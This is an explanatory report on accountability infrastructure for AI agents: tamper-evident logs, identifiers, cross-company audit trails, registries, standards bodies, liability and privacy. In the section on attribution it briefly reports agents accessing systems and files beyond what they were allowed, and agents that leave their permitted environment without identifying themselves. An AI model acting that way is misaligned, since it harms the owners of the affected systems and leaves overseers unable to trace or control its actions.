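| codes.example deletes the entry. | The freight company's next entry refers to it, and codes.example can't produce it. |
| The freight company changes the code in its copy of the reply. | codes.example's signature no longer matches. |
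| The freight company claims to have sent a better description of product 17. | codes.example has the signed request with the original description. |
| Both companies make the same change and sign again. | Nothing, unless an outsider kept earlier evidence. |

To cover the last case, each company can link its entries, with H again as the hash formula:

```text
link 1 = H(entry 1)
link 2 = H(link 1, entry 2)
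link 3 = H(link 2, entry 3)
```

The log's owner could still change entry 2 and recompute links 2 and 3, or delete the last entries and leave a shorter, valid chain. An outsider who holds a copy of link 3 would notice either change.

Traefik Labs, which makes the gateway, uses such outsiders and calls them witnesses. It claims they can detect a rewritten or shortened history even when the operator controls both the log and its signing key. This is a vendor's description of its own product, and witnesses can detect changes only to history they have already seen. If a witness collected a new link every hour, a dishonest operator would have up to an hour to alter an entry before the witness saw it.

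None of this forces codes.example to write an entry. The freight company has matching records only for messages that passed between the two companies. If codes.example handed product 17 to one of its own sub-agents and logged nothing, the freight company couldn't tell from its records that an entry was missing.

### Identifiers and named owners

A log needs a reliable way to identify one running agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. The paper compares this to the identifier of a particular Boeing 747, which distinguishes that aircraft and also leads to information about other aircraft of the same type. A company dealing with an instance could use its identifier to look up facts about that instance and the program it runs.

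Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most warranted where an AI system could have a large impact, for example when it makes financial transactions or contacts people. On that view, an agent that pays customs duty needs an identifier more than an agent that only suggests customs codes does. They also discuss how influential organisations could encourage the use of identifiers.

An agent's identifier helps a victim only if someone is accountable for the agent. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes that every AI identity have a designated human owner who is accountable in practice as well as on paper. After an incident, the organisation would identify the agent, reconstruct what it did, work out which controls failed, and assign accountability to the owner and the right level of management. This procedure suits a single organisation, but the freight company can't start it at codes.example.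 Knowing the owner's name would also do little good if that person couldn't switch the agent off.

Companies that deal with unknown agents need a way to identify the operators from outside. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) reports that there is no shared way to prove who owns an agent or is responsible for what it does. It describes DNSid, a proposal to tie each agent's lasting identity to an existing domain name. DNSid's developer belongs to Identity Digital, which runs domain registries and so would benefit from wider use of domains. As with ANS, an investigator could start from the domain but might still need the domain seller's customer records to find a company or person.

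The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged that it was too early to tell whether such frameworks would work at scale. It listed cost, integration with existing systems and resistance to tampering among the unsolved problems.

### A trail across several companies

The freight example involves two companies, but many jobs will involve more. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

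In this architecture, each party records its own part in the job. The user's software stores the request and any approvals, the agents store their decisions and the tasks they passed on, and the airline's booking service stores the result. Each request carries a shared "audit context", which contains a number identifying the whole job, references to earlier events, and the identities of whoever is acting and whoever they are acting for.

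Investigators could then compare the records in order. If the user's record contains a request for a cheap fare but the agency's message to the airline doesn't mention price, the agency's agent probably lost the instruction. No central system assembles this trail, so a company that fails to pass on the context leaves a gap in it.

The records must also include changes in authority. Suppose the clerk approves access to a chemical safety report at 10:12, halfway through the customs job. If the log held only the clerk's first grant, the agent's later access to the report would look unauthorised. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want each change recorded as it happens. They make it optional for an auditing system to add evidence from special hardware or entries in a transparency log.

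Agents can also keep their own audit stores and send each other copies of their records over the connection they already use. This avoids setting up an outside service but requires more trust in the operators. The architecture is for investigations after the event, and Kühlewind and Birkholz treat using the same records to block actions as out of scope.

### The AUDIT session at the IETF

Standardizing this architecture would require a group to work on it. In May 2026, Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* asked the IETF for a session on forming one. The IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* page describes such sessions as initial discussions of a topic.

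An early objection, raised by Thomas Fossati in the IETF thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, was that the subject had "quite a lot of overlap" with the work of other groups, including WIMSE and OAuth. The request lends this some support, since it lists six existing technologies and only one entirely new piece, a data model for the records. Its supporters argue that existing mechanisms each capture one part of an action, and that none connects what the user wanted with the delegations and the result across companies.

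The IETF declined the request on 6 July, according to the document history of Kühlewind's proposal, which gives no reason. The session still took place when the IETF met in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November. The agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions and set aside 30 minutes for discussing the scope and charter of a possible group, and 10 minutes for questions to the participants. Flanagan's account of the meeting, published on 1 December, mentions the session but doesn't report whether participants supported forming a group.

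### How long attribution took in two incidents

An intrusion into Hugging Face's systems took place from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely source on 20 July, about a week after the intrusion ended, according to its August *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

The second case took much longer to come out. An OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files in Australia on 18 June, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the files were on a statistics portal and that a government review found no access to sensitive personal data. The 84 days include any time before OpenAI noticed the access and any time between noticing it and informing the government, so they don't measure attribution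 alone.

Both incidents happened during testing, before the systems had reached customers, so a registry that lists agents when they go on sale would not have included them. An identifier might not have helped either, because an agent that has left its permitted environment may not present one.

A common format for incident reports might have helped more. A victim could send large operators the times of the suspicious activity and the addresses involved, and each operator could search its own logs. The method depends on operators keeping good logs and answering honestly, but it doesn't require the agent to identify itself.

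### Agents that won't register

The main objection to agent identifiers is that harmful agents won't carry them, because a criminal has no reason to register an agent under a name that can be traced to them. Registration alone would mostly identify operators who would have answered a complaint anyway.

Supporters reply that services can refuse or limit agents that don't identify themselves. In Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank advises government services to accept only verifiable agents and to keep a register of trusted ones. Honest operators would then have a reason to register, and dishonest ones could use fewer services.

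A service can refuse an agent only if it can recognise it as one. An agent that operates an ordinary web browser may pass as a person, and the US standards institute NIST is still working out baseline requirements for telling the two apart, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. An attacker could also steal a registered identity or register through a shell company. These methods take more effort than sending anonymous requests, and they may leave payment records or other evidence.

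Refusing unidentified requests also shuts out people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Flanagan mentions a person with a disability who needs help using websites, a contractor looking for new work without telling current clients, and someone managing a medical condition. If 2% of the unidentified requests to a service were harmful, refusing them all would block 49 harmless requests for every harmful one.

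In June 2026, a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, Biometric Update reports. The directive concerned people, not agents, but a service ordered to block unaccountable agents could similarly end up blocking every agent if it can't tell which ones are unaccountable.

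Limits that depend on the possible harm would burden honest users less. codes.example could let an unidentified agent classify five products a day and pay in advance for more. The freight company could require a named operator before letting any outside agent read its data sheets. An anonymous user would lose some services but could still get a customs code.

### What identifiers reveal about users

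Users of registered agents can lose privacy as well. Flanagan worries that when services exchange information to establish trust in an agent, they will be able to connect one person's activities in different places. An agent's instructions can reveal much more than a list of visited websites. Her example is a traveller who needs a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a price limit and arrives in time for a job interview the traveller's employer doesn't know about. If the agent showed the same identifier to a clinic, an airline and a recruiter, they could combine what each had learned.

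A pairwise identifier prevents the simplest form of this. The organisation that issues identifiers gives the user a different one for each service, for example by hashing the user's account together with the service's name and a secret number:

```text
identifier = H(secret, user, service)

user 52 at the clinic      8f21...
user 52 at the airline     c07a...
user 52 at the recruiter   3be9...
```

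The airline still recognises a returning customer and can block one who causes trouble. If the airline and the recruiter compare their lists, they find no match. The issuer knows the secret and can repeat the calculation, so a court could still order it to identify the user. The issuer could also link the user's activity across services itself, so users have to trust it. Services can also link the user's activity if the agent gives them all the same email address or payment card.

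Selective disclosure limits what a credential reveals. The issuer hashes each fact about the operator separately, with a random number added to each, and signs the list of hashes. The agent shows the signed list and reveals only the facts a service needs. codes.example could learn that a caller's operator is an insured company in the EU without learning which company.

The signed list can itself become an identifier, because two services that receive the same list can recognise it. To avoid this, an issuer can give the agent a batch of credentials to use once each. Some signature schemes instead let the agent produce a fresh proof each time.

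These methods conflict with a trail like the one Kühlewind and Birkholz propose, because a shared job number and a named user connect the records that pairwise identifiers keep separate. As a compromise, each company's log could hold a different identifier for the same user, which the issuer would connect to the others only after a serious complaint. Investigations would be slower, and companies couldn't trace a minor error without the issuer's help.

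### Who has to pay

Suppose the records prove that codes.example chose the wrong code. Customs can still demand the money from the freight company, because EU customs law makes whoever lodges a declaration responsible for its accuracy. Whether the freight company can recover its loss depends on what the two companies agreed, on national law, and on whether Example Codes Ltd has the money to pay. The service's published terms, which perhaps only an agent has read, might limit its liability to the price of the job.

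Much of the law that applies to agents predates them. At a conference panel covered by Biometric Update, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said that protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules. Those rules wouldn't help with a wrong customs code. The panel also discussed the large body of law on delegation, which developed around human representatives such as estate agents. Rinearson expects that long-term trust will require new regulation.

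In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a customer dealing directly with the airline, which is a simpler case than a chain of agents from several companies.

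The EU's revised product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates individuals for injury and certain other kinds of damage, so the freight company couldn't use it to recover a customs penalty.

In a dispute, a court would probably want to know whether an agent had authority for the particular act. Eichholtzer assessed how well existing public systems can answer such questions for government services:

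| Question | Her rating |
|---|---|
| Is this the person who approves the action? | Strong |
| On whose behalf is the agent acting? | Partial |
| May this person represent the company? | Weak |
| Does this action fall within the agent's authority? | "To be built" |

She wants every grant of authority to record who gave it, who may act for whom, what they may do, whether the grant is still valid and whether they may pass it on. The freight company's log has some of this. It records that clerk 17 let the agents read data sheets for the declaration, but not that the clerk had the company's permission to buy a classification service.

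Good records can also be used against the party that kept them. If codes.example had marked the code for product 17 as uncertain and an employee at the freight company had approved it anyway, the company's log would support codes.example's defence.

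## Who runs the registries and who sets the rules

Suppose the operator of tariffs.example tries to get rid of a competitor by falsely reporting codes.example to a marketplace as malware. The marketplace removes the entry that evening. New customers can no longer find codes.example, and its operator has to work out who made the decision and whether anyone can reverse it.

Whoever sets up a registry has to decide in advance who may register, who certifies that an agent matches its entry, who may remove an entry, and how the agent's operator can appeal. They also have to decide who is responsible for a wrong approval, for example if a registry marks an agent as "verified" and the agent then steals its customers' data.

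### Three ways to run a registry

One company can run the registry and make all these decisions. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is close to this, since Tech Times describes it as a managed directory for large organisations that want central control. In a federation, several registries follow common rules, and a central body can admit or expel them, as in the root design by Zhang and colleagues. An open network has no owner. The ERC-8004 registries come close to this, because anyone who pays the transaction fee can add an entry.

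| Decision | One company's registry | Federation under common rules | Open network with no owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may register | Whoever accepts the company's terms and passes its review | Whoever a member registry admits under the common rules | Anyone |
| Who certifies | The company, or testers it chooses | Certifiers that the federation recognises | Anyone, and each caller decides whom to believe |
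| Who may delist | The company | A registry can remove an agent, and the central body can remove a registry | Nobody, though search services can leave an entry out |
| How an operator appeals | To the company, then perhaps to a court | To a panel, if the rules provide one, then perhaps to a court | To each search service separately |
| Who answers for a wrong approval | The company, as far as its terms and the law allow | The registry that approved the agent, unless the rules share the cost | Usually the caller bears the loss |

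An open network has no owner who could remove codes.example because of a false report, but this also means nobody can remove a thief. Most callers will search the network through somebody's index, and the owner of a popular index can make an agent nearly invisible by leaving it out. There are no common rules on when an index owner may do this.

ANS has gatekeepers, although supporters of DNS-based schemes present such schemes as free of them. When the Linux Foundation (2026) announced its plans for the scheme in June, an Infoblox executive praised ANS for having "no proprietary namespace and no gatekeeper". But the operator of codes.example needs a domain seller to keep its domain active and a registration authority to admit its agent. If the seller suspends the domain, the operator loses its website and email along with the agent. ANS is better described as a federation, and its advantage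 is that an operator can choose between many domain sellers.

### What the standards projects have adopted

The table separates what existed by late 2026 from what was still a draft or a plan, because company announcements often make unfinished work sound complete. DAWN is a new IETF group working on agent discovery.

| Work | Adopted or in use | Draft, planned or undecided |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | Version 1.0 of the protocol | Long-term membership of its steering committee |
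| ANS | A steering committee, software and GoDaddy's own registry | The specifications |
| DNS-AID | Reference software and an Infoblox product | The specification, which is an individual draft |
| ARD | Version 0.91 and several search services | Its status, which is still "Proposal" |
| DAWN | A charter | All of its standards |
| NIST's agent identity project | A concept paper, a summary of comments and an online resource hub | A project description and a demonstration |

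The Linux Foundation hosts A2A, ANS and DNS-AID, but hosting a project doesn't mean choosing it over its rivals. It had already taken in AGNTCY, whose directory also helps agents find one another and whose first members were Cisco, Dell, Google Cloud, Oracle and Red Hat (Linux Foundation, 2025).

The Agentic AI Foundation (2025), which now holds both MCP and A2A, listed Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its platinum members when it opened in December 2025. In its early meetings, the foundation discussed how to divide decisions between its Governing Board and Technical Committee, and how to choose new projects. These bodies control the protocols, but a company that runs its own registry still sets that registry's terms.

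According to an online copy of the Agent2Agent (A2A) governance rules, companies appoint employees to the voting seats on the steering committee. The committee was due to choose a permanent arrangement 18 months after the project began, around December 2026, although A2A's move to the new foundation could change this. Meetings are meant to be open to the public, so the operator of codes.example could listen and contribute, but under the initial rules it could vote only if it held one of the appointed seats.

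In June, the Linux Foundation announced only an "intent to launch" the Agent Name Service (ANS). By November, the ANS website described it as a Linux Foundation project and offered software for running a registration authority. GoDaddy had meanwhile launched its own ANS Registry and called the scheme a "universal standard", according to TechRadar's *Feeling swamped by all the different AI agent names?*. The specification by Courtney and colleagues is meant only to inform readers, so publishing it in that form wouldn't make it an IETF standard.

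The Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) proposal has three named authors: Junjie Bu of Google, Shaun Smith of Hugging Face and R. V. Guha. Its current version leaves open which outside vocabularies registries should recognise, which gives a registry some power over which agents callers can find. If a registry ignores the customs association's term for the countries an agent covers, callers can't search by that term.

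### What the IETF has left out

The IETF had approved DAWN's charter by late October 2026. According to the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), the group will standardise how a client gets basic public information about an agent, such as its address, type and protocol. The group will consider building on DNS, which could help DNS-AID, but the charter doesn't commit it to any existing proposal.

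The charter covers discovery on a local network, inside an organisation, and between parties that already trust each other. It excludes searching the wider internet, ranking agents by ability, managing their identities and judging whether to trust them. It therefore doesn't cover the freight agent's search for an unknown customs classifier.

Eric Rescorla complained in the chat at a July session on forming the group that it planned to solve only "the problem that is really easy" (IETF, 2026). But engineers can probably finish a narrow standard sooner, and other groups already work on identity. The charter also allows DAWN or another group to take on the excluded subjects later. Until then, each registry has to decide for itself how to rank and vet agents.

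Participants in a second session that week considered forming a group on communication between agents. IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record shows of hands of 154 to 51 in favour of forming it, but 124 to 38 against its proposed scope. Although 137 participants offered to write or review documents, only 42 were willing to implement the protocols. One participant asked why the MCP and A2A communities would rebuild their systems on a new IETF layer when both protocols already worked at scale.

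Another, Naveed Ihsanullah, pointed out that sessions end and credentials expire, but an audit is useful only if somebody can identify who was responsible for the agent. He asked whether the group would treat lasting ownership as a missing piece or assume that others had covered it, and the minutes record no answer. A registry also needs to identify who is responsible. If it knows an operator only by an expired key, it can't notify the operator of a complaint or check who is appealing.

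The OAuth group has had trouble deciding which proposals to consider. According to the IETF's record of the group's June meeting, George Fletcher asked how the group should choose among AI drafts now that there were too many for one person to read.

W3C's *Proposed Group* (2026) announced a possible community group on an agent identity registry protocol at W3C, the web standards body. The group needed only five supporters to launch, so an operator that reads about a new "registry protocol" should check whether anyone has adopted it before building on it.

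### Who would profit

Domain and DNS companies are prominent among the backers of DNS-based identity. GoDaddy sells domains, helped write ANS and runs a registry for it. Infoblox sells DNS management and developed DNS-AID. The Linux Foundation (2026) also listed CSC, which manages domains for companies, as an initial member of DNS-AID. According to Tech Times, a paper by engineers at Verisign, which runs the .com registry, recommends DNS as the basis for finding agents.

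These companies would gain if every agent needed a domain, but the gain may be smaller than it looks because an operator that owns codes.example can create classifier.codes.example and any number of similar names without buying another domain. The companies could still earn money from registration, certificates and monitoring.

Agent Community, the group behind the rival AID record, lets members reserve .agent domain names for free. The reservations are non-binding because ICANN, which coordinates domain names, would first have to approve the .agent ending.

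Cloud companies benefit from directories that work best with their own services. If the freight company manages its agents in one cloud company's directory, it has to set up their identities and permissions again to move them elsewhere. Cloud companies also support open protocols, which make it easier to connect agents from different suppliers. Microsoft and Google, for example, belong to the Agentic AI Foundation and have promised or built support for ARD.

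Techzine reports that Infoblox and GoDaddy want trust decisions to rest on open signals that anyone can check, rather than on one vendor's private reputation scores. They also want agents' owners to keep control of their metadata. The argument suits their products, but it has some merit, because codes.example couldn't easily challenge a secret score. The freight company also needs evidence that the seller doesn't control, though, and a vendor could supply it by publishing its tests and letting operators dispute the results.

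### What governments require

The United States has relied mainly on voluntary standards for agent identity. In February 2026, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative to promote "industry-led technical standards" and avoid a fragmented market. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the initiative's three strands are industry standards with US leadership in international bodies, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

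NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) leads a project on identity. NCCoE's February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, includes open questions about what information an agent's identity should contain, whether the identity should last beyond a single task, and how to issue and revoke keys. Its question about identification concerns agents within an enterprise, an easier setting than calls between agents with no prior trust.

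The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a notice for a talk on 10 November that still called the demonstration project "planned". That month, the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments to help prepare a draft project description. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's new term for AI.)

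NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* gives more definite advice. People shouldn't lend agents their passwords, and each agent should have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. The post recommends starting with OAuth, SPIFFE and other existing standards. It acknowledges that consumer services are harder to protect, because a company has little control over a customer's agent and may mistake it for a person. None of this guidance binds private companies.

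The European Union's AI Act is binding and covers agents as AI systems. Its requirements depend mostly on what the agents do. A provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, has to manage risks, design the system to keep logs and allow human oversight, and register it in an EU database. These high-risk duties had not begun to apply by late 2026. Providers of systems that deal directly with people must also make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.

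codes.example would probably not count as high-risk, and its customers are other agents, so neither rule does much for the freight company. The EU database wouldn't replace an agent registry in any case. It holds descriptions of systems and their providers, not keys that a caller could use to check who has answered.

China also has binding registration rules, but they apply to services and algorithms. Since 2022, providers of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Rules from 2023 require generative AI services that could do the same to undergo a security assessment and make a similar filing. A customs classifier that serves only businesses would probably be exempt. The root design by Zhang and colleagues would go much further, but it is a research proposal.

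Singapore published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's access before deployment, keep named people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and inform its users. The framework is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that deploy agents, not those that run registries.

So even the binding rules would probably not require codes.example to register as an agent, or give it a special right of appeal if a marketplace removed it. Its recourse would depend on the marketplace's terms and on general contract and competition law.

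### Strict or open admission

A strict registry checks the company behind an agent, tests the agent and refuses it if anything looks wrong. This would have stopped some of the abuse on open marketplaces. ClawHub once let anyone with a week-old GitHub account publish, and ERC-8004 received many reviews from suspected false identities.

Strict checks also cost more per job for small operators. If a review costs $500 a year, an operator with 10,000 jobs pays 5 cents for each, but one with 100 jobs pays $5, which could be more than it charges. Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose 1,000 operators apply, 20 of them malicious, and the review correctly refuses 90% of the malicious ones but also refuses 10% of the rest:

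```text
malicious operators refused    90% of 20  = 18
honest operators refused       10% of 980 = 98
```

An appeal that reversed half of the wrong refusals would bring back 49 honest operators.

A registry's owner may also compete with the agents it reviews. Tech Times warns that separate platform registries would repeat the history of app stores, with agents on one platform reachable from another only through a commercial directory. An owner's rules can also affect competition after it has admitted a rival, as they did in Apple's App Store. In March 2024, the European Commission fined Apple, which sells its own music service on iPhones, over €1.8 billion for stopping music apps from telling iPhone users about cheaper subscriptions available elsewhere. Apple appealed. A registry owner with its own customs classifier could list codes.example but forbid that agent to mention a lower price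 on its own website.

Open admission prevents this kind of exclusion but leaves the checking to callers. A large importer can pay for hundreds of trial classifications, while a small one may just choose a famous brand. So open admission doesn't guarantee that small developers get customers, and a cheap, trustworthy check could help them more.

In a federation, removing a bad registry can also harm the honest operators it admitted. A similar problem arose with certificate authorities in 2011, when an intruder obtained hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google's domain, from the Dutch authority DigiNotar. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks. Its honest customers, including Dutch government websites, had to replace their certificates in a hurry. A federation therefore needs a way to move honest agents to another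 registry before it has to expel theirs.

Delisting a single agent involves a similar choice between speed and fairness. Let *p* be the chance that a report of malware is true, *H* the daily harm if a malicious agent stays listed, and *L* the daily sales an honest operator loses while it is delisted. If the marketplace wants to keep the total expected loss low, it should suspend the agent when:

```text
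p × H > (1 − p) × L
    p > L / (H + L)

H = $9,000 and L = $1,000:   p > 10%
```

With these figures, the marketplace should act on a report that has only slightly more than a 10% chance of being true. But if it suspends many agents on reports that weak, almost nine in ten of them will be honest. An honest agent would lose about $2,000 if its appeal took two days and $30,000 if it took a month, so a quick suspension is much easier to justify if appeals are also quick.

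The company running a registry doesn't have to judge disputes itself. With domain names, for example, trademark owners have been able to challenge many kinds of domain under a common policy since 1999. An outside panel decides whether the domain is confusingly similar to the trademark, whether its holder has a legitimate interest in it, and whether the holder registered and used it in bad faith. The panel can cancel or transfer the domain, and either side can still go to court.

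The domain procedure usually takes about two months, and a simple complaint at the largest provider costs $1,500. That may be acceptable for a dispute over a look-alike name, but it is too slow for a malware report and too expensive for many small operators. A marketplace could instead suspend codes.example immediately, tell its operator what was alleged, and give an outside reviewer who doesn't work for a competitor two days to decide.
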